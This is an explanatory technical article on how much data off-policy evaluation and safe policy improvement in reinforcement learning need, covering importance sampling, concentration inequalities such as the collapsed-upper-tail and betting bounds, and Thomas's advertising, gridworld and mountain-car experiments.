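# How much data off-policy evaluation and safe policy improvement need, and where they remain out of reach

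## What is being estimated, and why did the data requirement look prohibitive?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using data that a different rule generated. Safe policy improvement replaces the old rule with a new one, but only when the data make it very unlikely that the new one is worse. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. They matter most where trying out a bad rule would cost money or hurt someone. For example, a hospital with years of records of how its doctors treated a disease may want to know whether another treatment rule would do better before trying it on patients.

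### An advertising website

Thomas (2015) studied a less dramatic case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that is the starting point for much of this subject. When a user visits a company's website, software chooses which of two classes of advertisement to show, based on ten numbers that summarize what the company knows about the user. Users rarely click. Either way, the ten numbers change, and the user may come back later. Thomas cut each user's record off at ten visits because few users returned more often than that. The users in his experiments came from a simulator that Adobe had trained on real data from a large company's site.

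In the field's vocabulary, the ten numbers are the *state*, the class of advertisement is the *action*, and a click is a *reward* of 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the record of all the states, actions and rewards in one episode, which here is one user's visits. The *horizon*, L, is the largest number of decisions in a trajectory, here 10. The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here it is the number of clicks divided by ten, so a policy's expected return is its click-through rate. The *behavior policy* is the one the company was using when it recorded the data, and the *evaluation policy* is the one whose performance it wants to know.

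Choosing between the two classes by coin flip gives a click-through rate of 0.27%. Thomas's behavior policy achieves 0.432% and his evaluation policy about 0.496%. That improvement of nearly 15% amounts to six or seven extra clicks in ten thousand visits. At these rates, at least 95 of every 100 trajectories contain no clicks.

The usual mathematical model for such a problem is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each starting state, and fixed probabilities for the next reward and the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Thomas proves his results for a wider class, in which the software observes only part of the true state. This matters because ten numbers do not fully describe a person. He still assumes that the process stays the same from one trajectory to the next. In his example, this assumption fails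 when a bacterium becomes resistant to a drug after the hospital has collected its data. The old records would then make the drug look better than it is, and more records from the same period would not correct this.

### The two problems, stated exactly

*High-confidence off-policy evaluation* takes the recorded trajectories, an evaluation policy $\pi_e$ and a small number δ, and computes a lower bound on the policy's expected return $V(\pi_e)$ such that

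$$\Pr\big(V(\pi_e)\ge \text{bound}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The *confidence level* is 1 − δ, so δ = 0.05 gives a 95% lower bound. This means that if the company collected new records many times and recalculated the bound each time, at most one bound in twenty would exceed the true value. Thomas found that audiences often misread this. A computed bound of 0.8 does not mean that the policy has a 95% chance of scoring at least 0.8, because for that one number the statement is already either true or false.

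A bound is *exact* if its error rate provably stays at or below δ for any sample size, given the stated assumptions. It is *approximate* if the error rate is only close to δ, as with a t-test applied to data that are not quite normally distributed. Zero is a valid lower bound on any return that cannot be negative, but a useful bound must be high enough to act on, which usually means above the old policy's performance. The data requirement is the amount of data needed to get such a bound.

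In *safe policy improvement*, the user chooses a minimum performance level, typically that of the current policy, and the algorithm either returns a new policy or reports that it found no solution. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the conference paper that introduced the method, guarantees that the probability of returning a policy that performs below this level is at most δ.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. An algorithm that reports no solution 95% of the time and returns a terrible policy the other 5% meets it at δ = 0.05, even though every policy it returns is bad. Thomas gives this example himself, and dropped the paper's name for the method because it wrongly implied that an improvement would follow with high confidence.

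### Reweighting the old records

The standard tool for learning about one policy from another's data is *importance sampling*. Write $h$ for a trajectory with states $s_t$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$. The probability that a policy π produces it is

$$p(h\mid\pi)=d(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $d$ and $P$ describe the users and not the software. Nobody knows $d$ or $P$. But they are the same whichever policy is running, so they cancel when one divides the probability under the evaluation policy by the probability under the behavior policy $\pi_b$:

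$$w(h)=\frac{p(h\mid\pi_e)}{p(h\mid\pi_b)}=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

This ratio is the *importance weight*. Multiplying it by the return $G(h)$ gives the importance-weighted return, whose expected value over data from the behavior policy is

$$\sum_h p(h\mid\pi_b)\,\frac{p(h\mid\pi_e)}{p(h\mid\pi_b)}\,G(h)=\sum_h p(h\mid\pi_e)\,G(h)=V(\pi_e).$$

The average of the importance-weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the evaluation policy's performance. Brunskill (2020), in *Lecture 14*, points out that this estimator requires neither a model of the environment nor the Markov assumption. It uses the behavior policy's action probabilities, which a company that runs its own software can log but a hospital would normally have to estimate.

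To illustrate the identity, suppose each user visits twice, clicks on every class B advertisement they see, and never clicks on a class A one. The old policy shows B with probability 0.2 at each visit, and the new policy shows it with probability 0.8.

| Shown | Probability, old policy | Probability, new policy | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
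| A, B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, A | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

The new policy's true expected return is 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.64 = 0.8. The weighted returns, averaged with the old policy's probabilities, also give 0.08 + 0.08 + (0.04 × 16) = 0.8, whereas the raw returns under the old policy average only 0.2. The method therefore gives the right answer on average, but four fifths of that answer comes from the one user in twenty-five who saw B twice. With ten recorded users, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them saw B twice, and then the estimate cannot exceed 0.5. If at least one did, the estimate is at least 1.6, which is higher than any policy's return could be.

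The derivation also relies on a *support condition*, which requires that wherever the evaluation policy might take an action, the behavior policy has some chance of taking it too. Suppose the old policy had always shown A on the second visit. The sequences A, B and B, B would then never appear in the data, and the expected estimate would fall from 0.8 to 0.08. Because returns are nonnegative, leaving trajectories out of the sum can only lower the expected estimate. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves this in general. A lower bound computed from such data is therefore still valid, though it may be too low to be useful.

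Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, is usually more stable but can fail worse when the support condition is violated. Thomas gives a case with two equally likely outcomes, worth 0 and 1, where the data only ever contain the second. The weighted estimate settles at 1, although the true value is 0.5. Even when the support condition holds, the data may rarely contain the needed action, since a one-in-a-million chance of it is enough to satisfy the condition. The literature uses the term *coverage* for how often the data contain the states and actions that the evaluation policy would reach.

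### Why the problems looked hopeless

To turn an average into a guaranteed bound one needs a concentration inequality, a theorem about how far a sample average can stray from the true mean. The textbook choice is the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality. For n independent values between 0 and b, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true mean}\ \ge\ \text{sample mean}-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

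The data requirement is so large because it depends on b, the largest value that could occur, even if nothing close to it ever has. If the company had tested the new policy directly, b would be 1, and about 150 users would bring the margin down to 0.1 at 95% confidence. In the two-visit example, b is 16, and the same margin takes about 38,000 users. With ten visits and the same odds at each, b is 4 to the tenth power, or about a million, and the margin takes more than 160 trillion users.

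Thomas and colleagues found something similar when they tried the inequality on a standard test problem, a version of mountain car with a horizon of 20, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. From 100,000 trajectories, the average importance-weighted return was 0.191. The largest value in the data was around 316, but the largest possible value was about $10^{9.4}$, or 2.5 billion. The resulting 95% lower bound was −5,831,000, even though the quantity being estimated cannot be negative. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of trajectories, reducing it to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ trajectories.

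Thomas writes that he began with little hope. His first trials combined ordinary importance sampling with this inequality, and they needed millions of trajectories to get a decent lower bound for a problem with two states and two actions, about as small as a sequential decision problem can be. The arithmetic above makes this easy to believe, but he mentions the trials only in his conclusion and doesn't give the horizon or the policies, so they are better read as a recollection than as a measurement.

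### The comparison with earlier guarantees

Existing reinforcement learning algorithms with proven guarantees also needed discouraging amounts of data. One family is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. A PAC algorithm guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, its expected return comes within ε of the best possible after a fixed number of time steps. That number may grow only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and a term for how far ahead rewards count. Thomas cites a 2012 algorithm by Lattimore and Hutter that would need roughly $10^{17}$ time steps for a problem like his gridworld, a four-by-four board on which an agent walks to a goal in at most 100 moves. He says his own methods need about $10^3$ time steps for a first high-confidence improvement.

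The other point of comparison is *conservative policy iteration*, from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The algorithm runs the current policy to collect data, computes a candidate policy from them, and runs the current policy again to test the candidate statistically. It then either adopts the candidate and repeats, or stops. With high probability, every adopted policy is better than the last. The data needed per round grow with 1/ε², where a smaller ε means stopping closer to the optimum. For a finite set of candidate policies, they also grow with the square of the number of actions.

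Thomas says that PAC methods and conservative policy iteration need hundreds of thousands to millions of trajectories, compared with tens to hundreds for his own. These figures are rough, and the first range probably fits conservative policy iteration better than PAC methods. At 100 moves per episode, the $10^{17}$ time steps for PAC methods make at least $10^{15}$ episodes, a billion times more than a million.

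The bigger problem is that the guarantees differ in kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC algorithm gets near the optimum on every problem of a given size, using an amount of data that can be calculated before any is collected. Conservative policy iteration has the same kind of guarantee that it will change and improve the policy as long as the current one is far enough from optimal. Thomas's algorithms aren't guaranteed to find an improvement. Even an algorithm that always reports no solution is safe by his definition, and it needs no data. His "tens to hundreds" therefore describes how soon his algorithms found improvements in particular experiments, while the figures for PAC algorithms and conservative policy iteration are worst-case sample sizes derived from proofs.

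Thomas concedes most of this and calls the comparison unfair to conservative policy iteration. Kakade and Langford's sample sizes leave out the constants and show how the requirement scales, and Thomas doubts that anyone meant them for practical use. Their algorithm also needs to restart the process from a chosen distribution of states, which a website cannot do with its visitors. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), guarantees of this type hold only in tabular or near-tabular settings, roughly those where the algorithm can keep a separate entry for each state. So the stronger guarantee is also harder to obtain in practice. The ratio between Thomas's numbers and the PAC numbers is therefore a poor measure of how much more efficient his methods are, though none of this makes his numbers wrong.

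### The claim

Thomas considers his main contribution to be the argument that high-confidence off-policy evaluation and safe policy improvement are tractable, rather than any algorithm. By tractable he means that the amount of historical data needed to bound an untried policy's performance tightly, or to find a policy with a high lower bound, is "not as prohibitive as we expected". He revised that expectation because of a new concentration inequality that does not depend on b. His evidence comes from experiments on the gridworld, mountain car and the advertising simulator, and he calls the result "indisputable". To judge whether a data requirement is realistic, he treats 100,000 users as an ordinary amount of data for the advertising client.

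In the same passage, he says that the problems are tractable for some applications, more than he had anticipated, but that many others remain out of reach, especially those where the behavior and evaluation policies are very different or the trajectories are particularly long. He does not quantify either condition. The two are hard to separate because the importance weight is a product over the whole trajectory, so a modest difference between the policies at each step can become an enormous one by the end.

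## How much data does a guaranteed lower bound on an untried policy need?

Thomas generated 500,000 trajectories in his gridworld with a policy that picks one of the four directions at random, and used them to evaluate a policy that heads quickly for the goal. The importance-weighted returns averaged 0.900, which matches the second policy's true expected return to three decimal places. But about 70% of the individual values were close to zero, and the largest was 68.261, although no actual return exceeds 1. The largest possible value was about 9 × 10<sup>59</sup>, because each random move has probability 1/4, so a trajectory of a hundred moves can multiply the weight by nearly 4 a hundred times.

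A distribution like this has a *heavy upper tail*, meaning rare, very large values account for much of its average. How much data a guaranteed lower bound needs depends mostly on how the inequality used to derive it handles that tail.

### What each inequality depends on

The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality from the previous section uses only the sample average and b, the largest value that could occur. Its margin shrinks in proportion to b/√n. The *empirical Bernstein* inequality, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, also uses the sample variance s². With probability at least 1 − δ,

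$$\text{true mean}\ \ge\ \bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

The range b is now divided by n instead of √n, which is a large improvement when b is the main problem, but still not enough if b is in the billions.

Anderson's inequality (1969) uses the whole sample. Sort the values so that $z_1\le\dots\le z_n$ and set $z_0=0$. Then, with the constant that Massart derived in 1990,

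$$\text{true mean}\ \ge\ z_n-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\,\min\left\{1,\ \frac{i}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right\} .$$

The square root is the half-width of a band around the sample's cumulative distribution that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula computes the lowest mean that any distribution in the band could have. In effect, it replaces the largest values, which make up a fraction of the data equal to the half-width, with zeros. The formula uses the largest observed value, not the largest possible one. But the inequality requires identically distributed values, so all the data must come from one behavior policy.

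In the mountain-car data, the half-width with 100,000 trajectories is 0.0043, so Anderson's inequality treats the 430 or so largest values as if they were zero. The resulting 95% bound was 0.055, compared with a sample average of 0.191. Those 430 trajectories, fewer than one in two hundred, therefore supplied about 70% of the average.

### Cutting off the tail

Most of the caution about b is unnecessary for a lower bound. A sample average can exceed the true mean only if the sample happens to contain too many large values. If the sample contains nothing near a billion, values of that size cannot have inflated its average. They may still exist, but that would only make the true mean higher than it looks.

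Thomas and colleagues turned this into an inequality. Choose a threshold c before looking at the data, and replace every importance-weighted return $X_i$ that exceeds c by c itself:

$$Y_i=\min\{X_i,\,c\}.$$

Lowering some values can only lower the mean, so $E[Y_i]\le E[X_i]$. Any valid lower bound on the mean of the Y's is therefore also a valid lower bound on the evaluation policy's expected return. And since the Y's lie between 0 and c, the empirical Bernstein inequality applies to them with c in place of b:

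$$V(\pi_e)\ \ge\ \bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

The dissertation calls this the *collapsed upper tail* (CUT) inequality. Its general form allows a different threshold for each trajectory, so it can combine data from several behavior policies. It also holds when the support condition fails.

If c is too large, the last term loosens the bound just as b did, and if it is too small, truncation discards real value. But one cannot try many thresholds on the data and keep the best, because the empirical Bernstein inequality requires a range that does not depend on the values it is applied to. Bottou and colleagues, who independently developed a similar method by 2013, set the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the data and replaced larger weights with zero. Because this threshold depends on the data, their bound is only approximate.

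Thomas and his coauthors split the data instead. They use one part to predict the bound that the rest would give for each c, pick the c with the highest predicted bound, and compute the actual bound from the rest alone. The conference paper sets aside a twentieth of the trajectories for choosing c, and the dissertation sets aside a fifth. Thomas calls the scheme ad hoc, but it can waste at most the fraction set aside.

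On the mountain-car data, the best threshold was around 100. These are the resulting 95% lower bounds:

| Inequality | Value that determines the range penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| CUT | the chosen threshold, about 100 | 0.154 |
| Anderson | the largest observed value, about 316 | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | the largest possible value, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Chernoff-Hoeffding | the largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |

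At a threshold of 100, the range term in the CUT inequality is only about 0.009. The remaining 0.028 of the gap between the bound and the sample average comes mainly from the variance and from the value lost above the threshold.

The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. Both negative bounds imply a largest possible value of about 1.5 billion, but the paper puts it at about 10<sup>9.4</sup>, or 2.5 billion. With 2.5 billion, the two bounds would have been about −216,000 and −9.7 million. The two useful bounds are unaffected because they don't involve the largest possible value.

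The gridworld experiments gave the same ranking. Empirical Bernstein, Chernoff-Hoeffding and an inequality that takes the median of several group averages never produced a lower bound above zero. CUT was the tightest exact bound in almost every case. Anderson's was sometimes tighter with few trajectories, but both were then too loose to be of much use.

### The advertising tests

The dissertation's advertising test is the best case for the claim that a useful bound needs only a realistic amount of data. Thomas drew 100,000 simulated users. The behavior policy, with its click-through rate of 0.432%, chose the advertisements for 90% of them, and a coin flip chose for the other 10%, because companies commonly keep a random group for statistical purposes. The exact 95% lower bound on the new policy's click-through rate was 0.447%. Its true rate, measured by running it on two million simulated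 users, was 0.496%. (One sentence in the dissertation gives 0.447% as the true rate, which is evidently a slip.)

So the company could have concluded from old data alone, with 95% confidence, that the new policy was better. But it could have guaranteed an improvement of only about 3%, when the actual improvement was nearly 15%.

Part of this gap arises because clicks are so rare that any method needs many users. Even if all 100,000 users had seen the new policy instead of another policy, the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality would have given a lower bound of only 0.11%.

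The conference paper reports a harder test. The simulator came from a different company's data, the horizon was 20 instead of 10, and 31 numbers instead of 10 described each user. The behavior policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user and the evaluation policy earned 0.086, about 12% more. Thomas and colleagues needed about two million trajectories before the 95% lower bound, 0.077, exceeded the behavior policy's performance. They thought so small a guaranteed improvement might not be worth the cost of switching. Three million more trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803.

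By a rough calculation that assumes clicks on different visits are independent, a few tens of thousands of users who had seen the new policy would have been enough to prove an improvement in either test. This suggests that using another policy's data increased the number of users needed by a factor of at least dozens in the harder test, but by a much smaller factor in the easier one. The difference can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone, because the tests also differed in other ways. For example, the dissertation used a better estimator.

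Two million is still feasible for a website with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but not for most hospitals. Both tests also used simulated users, so the process stayed the same from one user to the next and the behavior policy's probabilities were known exactly. The tests show that the statistics work under these assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for real users.

### Weighting each reward separately

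The estimator that the dissertation uses for its exact bounds is a version of *per-decision importance sampling*. A click on the first visit cannot depend on which advertisement the software shows on the second. Instead of weighting the whole return at once, the per-decision estimator therefore multiplies each reward only by the probability ratios up to that point:

$$\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t\prod_{j=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_b(a_j\mid s_j)}$$

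for rewards between 0 and 1, as in the advertising problem. It is still unbiased.

In the two-visit example from the previous section, a user who saw class B twice had a weighted return of 16. Per-decision weights reduce this to 10, with 4 × 0.5 from the first click and 16 × 0.5 from the second. The weighted return for a user who saw B and then A rises from 0.5 to 2, and the values for the other two sequences are unchanged. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls from 9.7 to 4.0.

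In the gridworld, per-decision weights reduced the largest observed value from 68.261 to 1.601. But most gridworld rewards are negative, and a negative reward with an enormous weight could push the estimate down to about −10<sup>58</sup>. The CUT inequality requires values that cannot fall below zero, so Thomas subtracts the smallest possible reward from every reward before weighting and corrects for this afterwards. This *normalized* version is never negative, but its largest observed value was 60.494, which undoes most of the reduction. Across his experiments, the normalized version typically had a mean squared error 1.5 to 15 times lower than ordinary importance sampling.

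Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights. Its mean squared error was typically several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary importance sampling's, and its estimates always stay between 0 and 1. Thomas improved it by applying it separately to the reward at each time step. But these estimators are biased and are not averages of independent terms, so the exact inequalities above do not cover them, and the resulting bound is only approximate.

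### Approximate bounds and their error rates

The simplest approximate bound comes from Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution:

$$\text{true mean}\ \ge\ \bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} .$$

For large samples and 95% confidence, the factor t is about 1.64, and the corresponding factor in the empirical Bernstein inequality is 2.72. The data needed for a given margin grows with the square of this factor, so even when the inequality's range term is negligible, the exact bound needs about 2.7 times as much data.

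The *bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap*, or BCa, makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It draws 2,000 new data sets of the same size from the recorded trajectories, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate on each. The lower bound is roughly the fifth percentile of these estimates, adjusted for bias and skew. The method also works with weighted importance sampling, and this combination gave the tightest bounds in all of Thomas's experiments. The bound is approximate because the method uses the recorded trajectories in place of the true distribution, and resampling them cannot produce a rare but important trajectory that is missing from the data.

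Thomas measured how often the 95% lower bounds exceeded the true mean, using samples of 5 to 2,000 draws from a gamma distribution and a million trials. The exact bounds, CUT and Anderson, never exceeded it. The t-test's error rate started below the permitted 5% and rose toward it as the samples grew, while BCa's stayed somewhat above 5% for most sample sizes. The t-test is conservative here because a sample from a distribution with a long upper tail usually underestimates the mean.

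The gamma distribution has a far milder tail than importance-weighted returns, though he says the two are similar. The gamma distribution's standard deviation is smaller than its mean, whereas the mountain-car data included a value of 316 despite averaging 0.191. The error rates he measured on the gridworld, mountain car and the advertising simulator are better evidence. Where the evaluation policy was at least as good as the behavior policy, the approximate methods had error rates around, and sometimes above, 5%, while the exact methods stayed near zero. But he ran only 100 trials per setting, so a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate of 8 or 9%.

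He also suggests that BCa may be reliable enough even for high-risk applications, noting that medical researchers often use it. That is a weak argument, since medical data rarely have tails like these. In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) are more cautious, and write that the t-test and several bootstrap methods, including BCa, are known to exceed their stated error rates for certain distributions. A common rule of thumb is to trust the t-test beyond 30 samples, but they warn that averages of importance-weighted values can remain skewed at much larger sample sizes.

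### A pair of policies that defeats both kinds of bound

Two of the gridworld policies disagree strongly. Policy 4 is nearly optimal, with an expected return of 0.97, and policy 3 is mediocre, with 0.90. In one square, from which an agent can collect the same positive reward repeatedly, policy 4 moves down with probability 0.993 and right with probability 0.006. Policy 3 moves down with probability 0.340 and right with probability 0.463. Data from policy 4 therefore rarely contain moves that policy 3 makes often.

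Thomas tried to bound policy 3's return with up to 10,000 trajectories from policy 4. The exact bounds were valid but stayed far below 0.90. The BCa bound on the weighted estimator looked much better, but with few trajectories it often exceeded the true value, and even its average over the trials was too high.

This happens because weighted importance sampling initially estimates the behavior policy's performance, here 0.97. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that trajectory's own return. The estimate moves toward the evaluation policy's performance only as informative trajectories are added. Bootstrapping does not reveal this problem, because all of the resampled data sets share it.

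Thomas considers the failure concerning but "not damning". The false bounds were still reasonable lower bounds on the behavior policy's return, so they would rarely have led anyone to conclude that policy 3 was better than policy 4. When he counted as errors only the bounds that exceeded the returns of both policies, the error rate was acceptable. This defense is fair if the only question is whether to replace the current policy. It does not help a user who needs to know that a new policy meets an absolute standard, such as a maximum rate of complications, because the bound would apply to the behavior policy instead of the new one.

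When the roles were reversed, with policy 3 supplying the data and policy 4 being evaluated, the estimates themselves failed. Policy 4 follows one path about half of the time, but policy 3 follows it with a probability of about 10<sup>−47</sup>, so it will never appear in any real data set. Under ordinary importance sampling, more than half of the correct answer comes from this path. After four million trajectories, the weighted estimates had moved little from 0.90 toward 0.97.

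Policy 5 is a slightly more deterministic version of policy 4. Data from policy 4 work well for evaluating it because both policies choose the same moves with near certainty, so near-certain choices are not a problem in themselves.

### Later bounds that need no model

Later work has tightened the exact bounds without assuming a model of the environment. Phan and colleagues prove that one of their bounds is at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample when the values have a known minimum and maximum. Anderson's method draws one band around the sample's distribution, while theirs simulates where the sample might fall within the true distribution and finds the most extreme mean compatible with each simulation. In their tests on simulated data, their bound was substantially tighter than Anderson's for many distributions.

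For long trajectories, their bound is probably little tighter than Anderson's, because the two become identical when the range extends to infinity on the side of the tail, and a largest possible value in the billions is close to that case. They also mention a bound by Gaffke (2005) that is remarkably tight in practice, but nobody had proved it valid when they wrote.

A different approach derives bounds from betting. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) uses it for *contextual bandits*, which are problems with a single decision per trajectory. In its simplest form, suppose that someone claims the true mean is at most m. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim, choosing each stake $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1/m on the basis of earlier data only. After n observations the gambler has

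$$W_n(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)\big)$$

dollars. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and Ville's inequality limits the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. One can therefore reject every m for which it does, and the smallest m that survives is an exact lower bound. Since the X's are never negative, no factor in the product can fall below zero, however large the X's might become. The largest possible value never enters the calculation.

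The paper reports that its bounds are not much wider than approximate ones, but it had no theory of their width. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) improved on these bounds and gave a version whose width can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n if the weighted rewards have finite variance, even when the weights have no upper limit. Its example is a trial that assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Most of the weights are 5, but the largest is 1000, so a bound that depends on the largest weight will be much wider than one that depends on the variance in the data.

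Their bounds also hold at every sample size simultaneously. This matters because people look at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. Thomas and colleagues, for example, calculated a bound from two million trajectories, then from five million, and then from six million after running the new policy on another million. An ordinary 95% bound covers only one calculation, at a sample size fixed in advance, so the chance that at least one of three such bounds is wrong could be as high as 15%. With a 95% anytime-valid bound, that chance is at most 5%, however many times the bound is calculated.

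These results are for contextual bandits, which involve only one decision at a time, so they don't show that long trajectories are easy to handle. The betting argument also works if a whole trajectory is treated as a single decision, since it only needs independent, nonnegative values with the right mean. But the trajectory's weight is then a product over all its steps, and the variance of that weight can be enormous.

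The table shows how much data the newer bounds save in the two-visit example, where the new policy's true return is 0.8. It gives the rough number of users needed, in a typical sample, for a 95% lower bound to reach 0.7. The betting figures assume the best constant stake, which in practice one would have to learn from the data, using somewhat more users' data.

| Method | Type of bound | Weighting the whole return | Weighting each click separately |
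|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff-Hoeffding | exact | 38,000 | 15,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | exact | 9,700 | 4,500 |
| Betting | exact | 5,200 | 2,100 |
| t-test | approximate | 2,600 | 1,100 |

Better weighting and a better inequality together reduce the requirement by a factor of about 18 while keeping the guarantee. But about 150 users who had seen the new policy would have been enough, even with Chernoff-Hoeffding. Most of that difference comes from the variance of the weights, so changing the inequality cannot remove it.

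More recent papers use more of the information in the importance weights. When the support condition holds, the weights have an expected value of exactly 1. If the weights in a sample average well below 1, the sample must contain too few of the trajectories that the evaluation policy favors. Weighted importance sampling uses this fact but introduces bias. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) describes a betting method, Norm-Bet, that also uses it and keeps the exact guarantee. The paper presents Norm-Bet as a baseline and claims no new optimality result.

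Another option is to assume less about the tail. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) analyzes an estimator for bandits, assuming a limit on the average of the weighted reward raised to some power between 1 and 2. This assumption can hold even if the weighted rewards have infinite variance. However, a user would have to know the limit to compute a numerical guarantee, and could not learn it from a sample that has missed the tail.

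*SNPL* (2025), a method for choosing policies that must satisfy several objectives at once, still uses an older tool, an empirical Bernstein inequality, to build its finite-sample lower bounds. According to the paper, these bounds may be conservative in practice.

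## How much data does a safe improvement need?

The bounds in the previous section apply to a policy that somebody has already chosen. Safe policy improvement also has to find the policy, which uses some of the data. In the 2015 experiments, improvement still often needed less data than evaluation, sometimes only tens or hundreds of trajectories. This is probably because the algorithm could choose a policy that was easy to evaluate, and because the old policies were easy to beat.

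### Search on one fifth, test on the rest

The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* takes a set of trajectories, a minimum performance level and an error allowance δ. It has three steps:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single policy, the *candidate*.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected return from the test set, at confidence 1 − δ. If the bound reaches the minimum level, return the candidate. Otherwise report "no solution found".

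The candidate depends only on the training set, so on the test set it is equivalent to a policy fixed in advance, and the bound exceeds its true return with probability at most δ. The algorithm can output a policy whose true return is below the minimum level only when the bound is too high. The guarantee therefore holds however poor the search is, though a poor search will usually end in "no solution found".

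The search does affect how much data the algorithm needs. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would propose the policy with the highest estimated return, but that policy may differ so much from the old one that its lower bound is useless. The 2015 algorithm instead predicts the bound the test set would give for each policy it considers. With the CUT inequality, it makes this prediction using the formula from the previous section, with the average and variance from the training set and n equal to the number of trajectories in the test set. The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose predicted bound reaches the minimum level. If there are none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.

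The same formula shows why the exact version fails on very small data sets. With 50 trajectories, the test set contains 40. Since the algorithm only considers truncation thresholds of at least 1, the range term alone subtracts at least 0.22 from a return between 0 and 1, at 95% confidence. With 900 trajectories, that term can be as small as 0.012.

Thomas calls the one-fifth split a heuristic. He also mentions that in some preliminary tests, candidates that the search predicted would pass often failed.

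### Why the algorithm tests only one candidate

Suppose a company tests two new policies on all of its data, and both are worse than the current one. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. The company makes a mistake if either passes, so its error rate can be as high as 10%. With twenty bad candidates and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. With a hundred, it can be as high as 99.4%. Errors on shared data are not independent, but if each of k candidates has up to a δ chance of passing by luck, the overall error rate can still be as high as kδ, up to a maximum of 100%.

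An optimizer makes this worse because it may compare thousands of policies, and it tends to select those whose estimates happen to be too high on the data it searches. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*. When Thomas chose the candidate and tested it on the same data, he found error rates that were "significantly too large". His algorithm avoids the problem by keeping the test set out of the search and using it for only one test.

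### Limiting the distance from the old policy

The search can still overfit because of the same kind of luck. With only ten training trajectories, some policy will look excellent on those ten and then fail the test. This wastes the data, though the guarantee still holds.

To limit it, the algorithm can restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy π:

$$\mu(a\mid s)=\lambda\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_0(a\mid s).$$

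If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The largest possible importance ratio for that action therefore falls from 2.5 to 1.75. Over ten such decisions, the largest possible importance weight falls from about 9,500 to about 270.

A small λ prevents overfitting but also rules out large improvements. The algorithm chooses λ by *cross-validation*. It divides the training set into as many as twenty parts, searches for a policy using all but one, and scores that policy on the part it left out. It repeats this for each part and for different values of λ, keeps the λ with the best score, and then searches for a policy using the whole training set. With 50 trajectories in total, the training set has ten, which the algorithm divides into five parts of two.

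### The 2015 results

Thomas and his coauthors ran the algorithm on three simulated problems at 95% confidence, with the old policy's performance as the minimum level. They compared exact bounds from the CUT inequality with approximate ones from the bootstrap.

| Problem | Actions | Maximum decisions | Trajectories for an improvement, exact bounds | Trajectories for an improvement, bootstrap bounds |
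|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified gridworld | 4 | 10 | 700 | 50, with cross-validation |
| Mountain car | 3 | 100 | 900, or 400 with cross-validation | 50 |
| Advertising | 2 | 10 | "a few thousand" in the text; plot starts at 10,000 | 1,000 in the text; plot starts at 10,000 |

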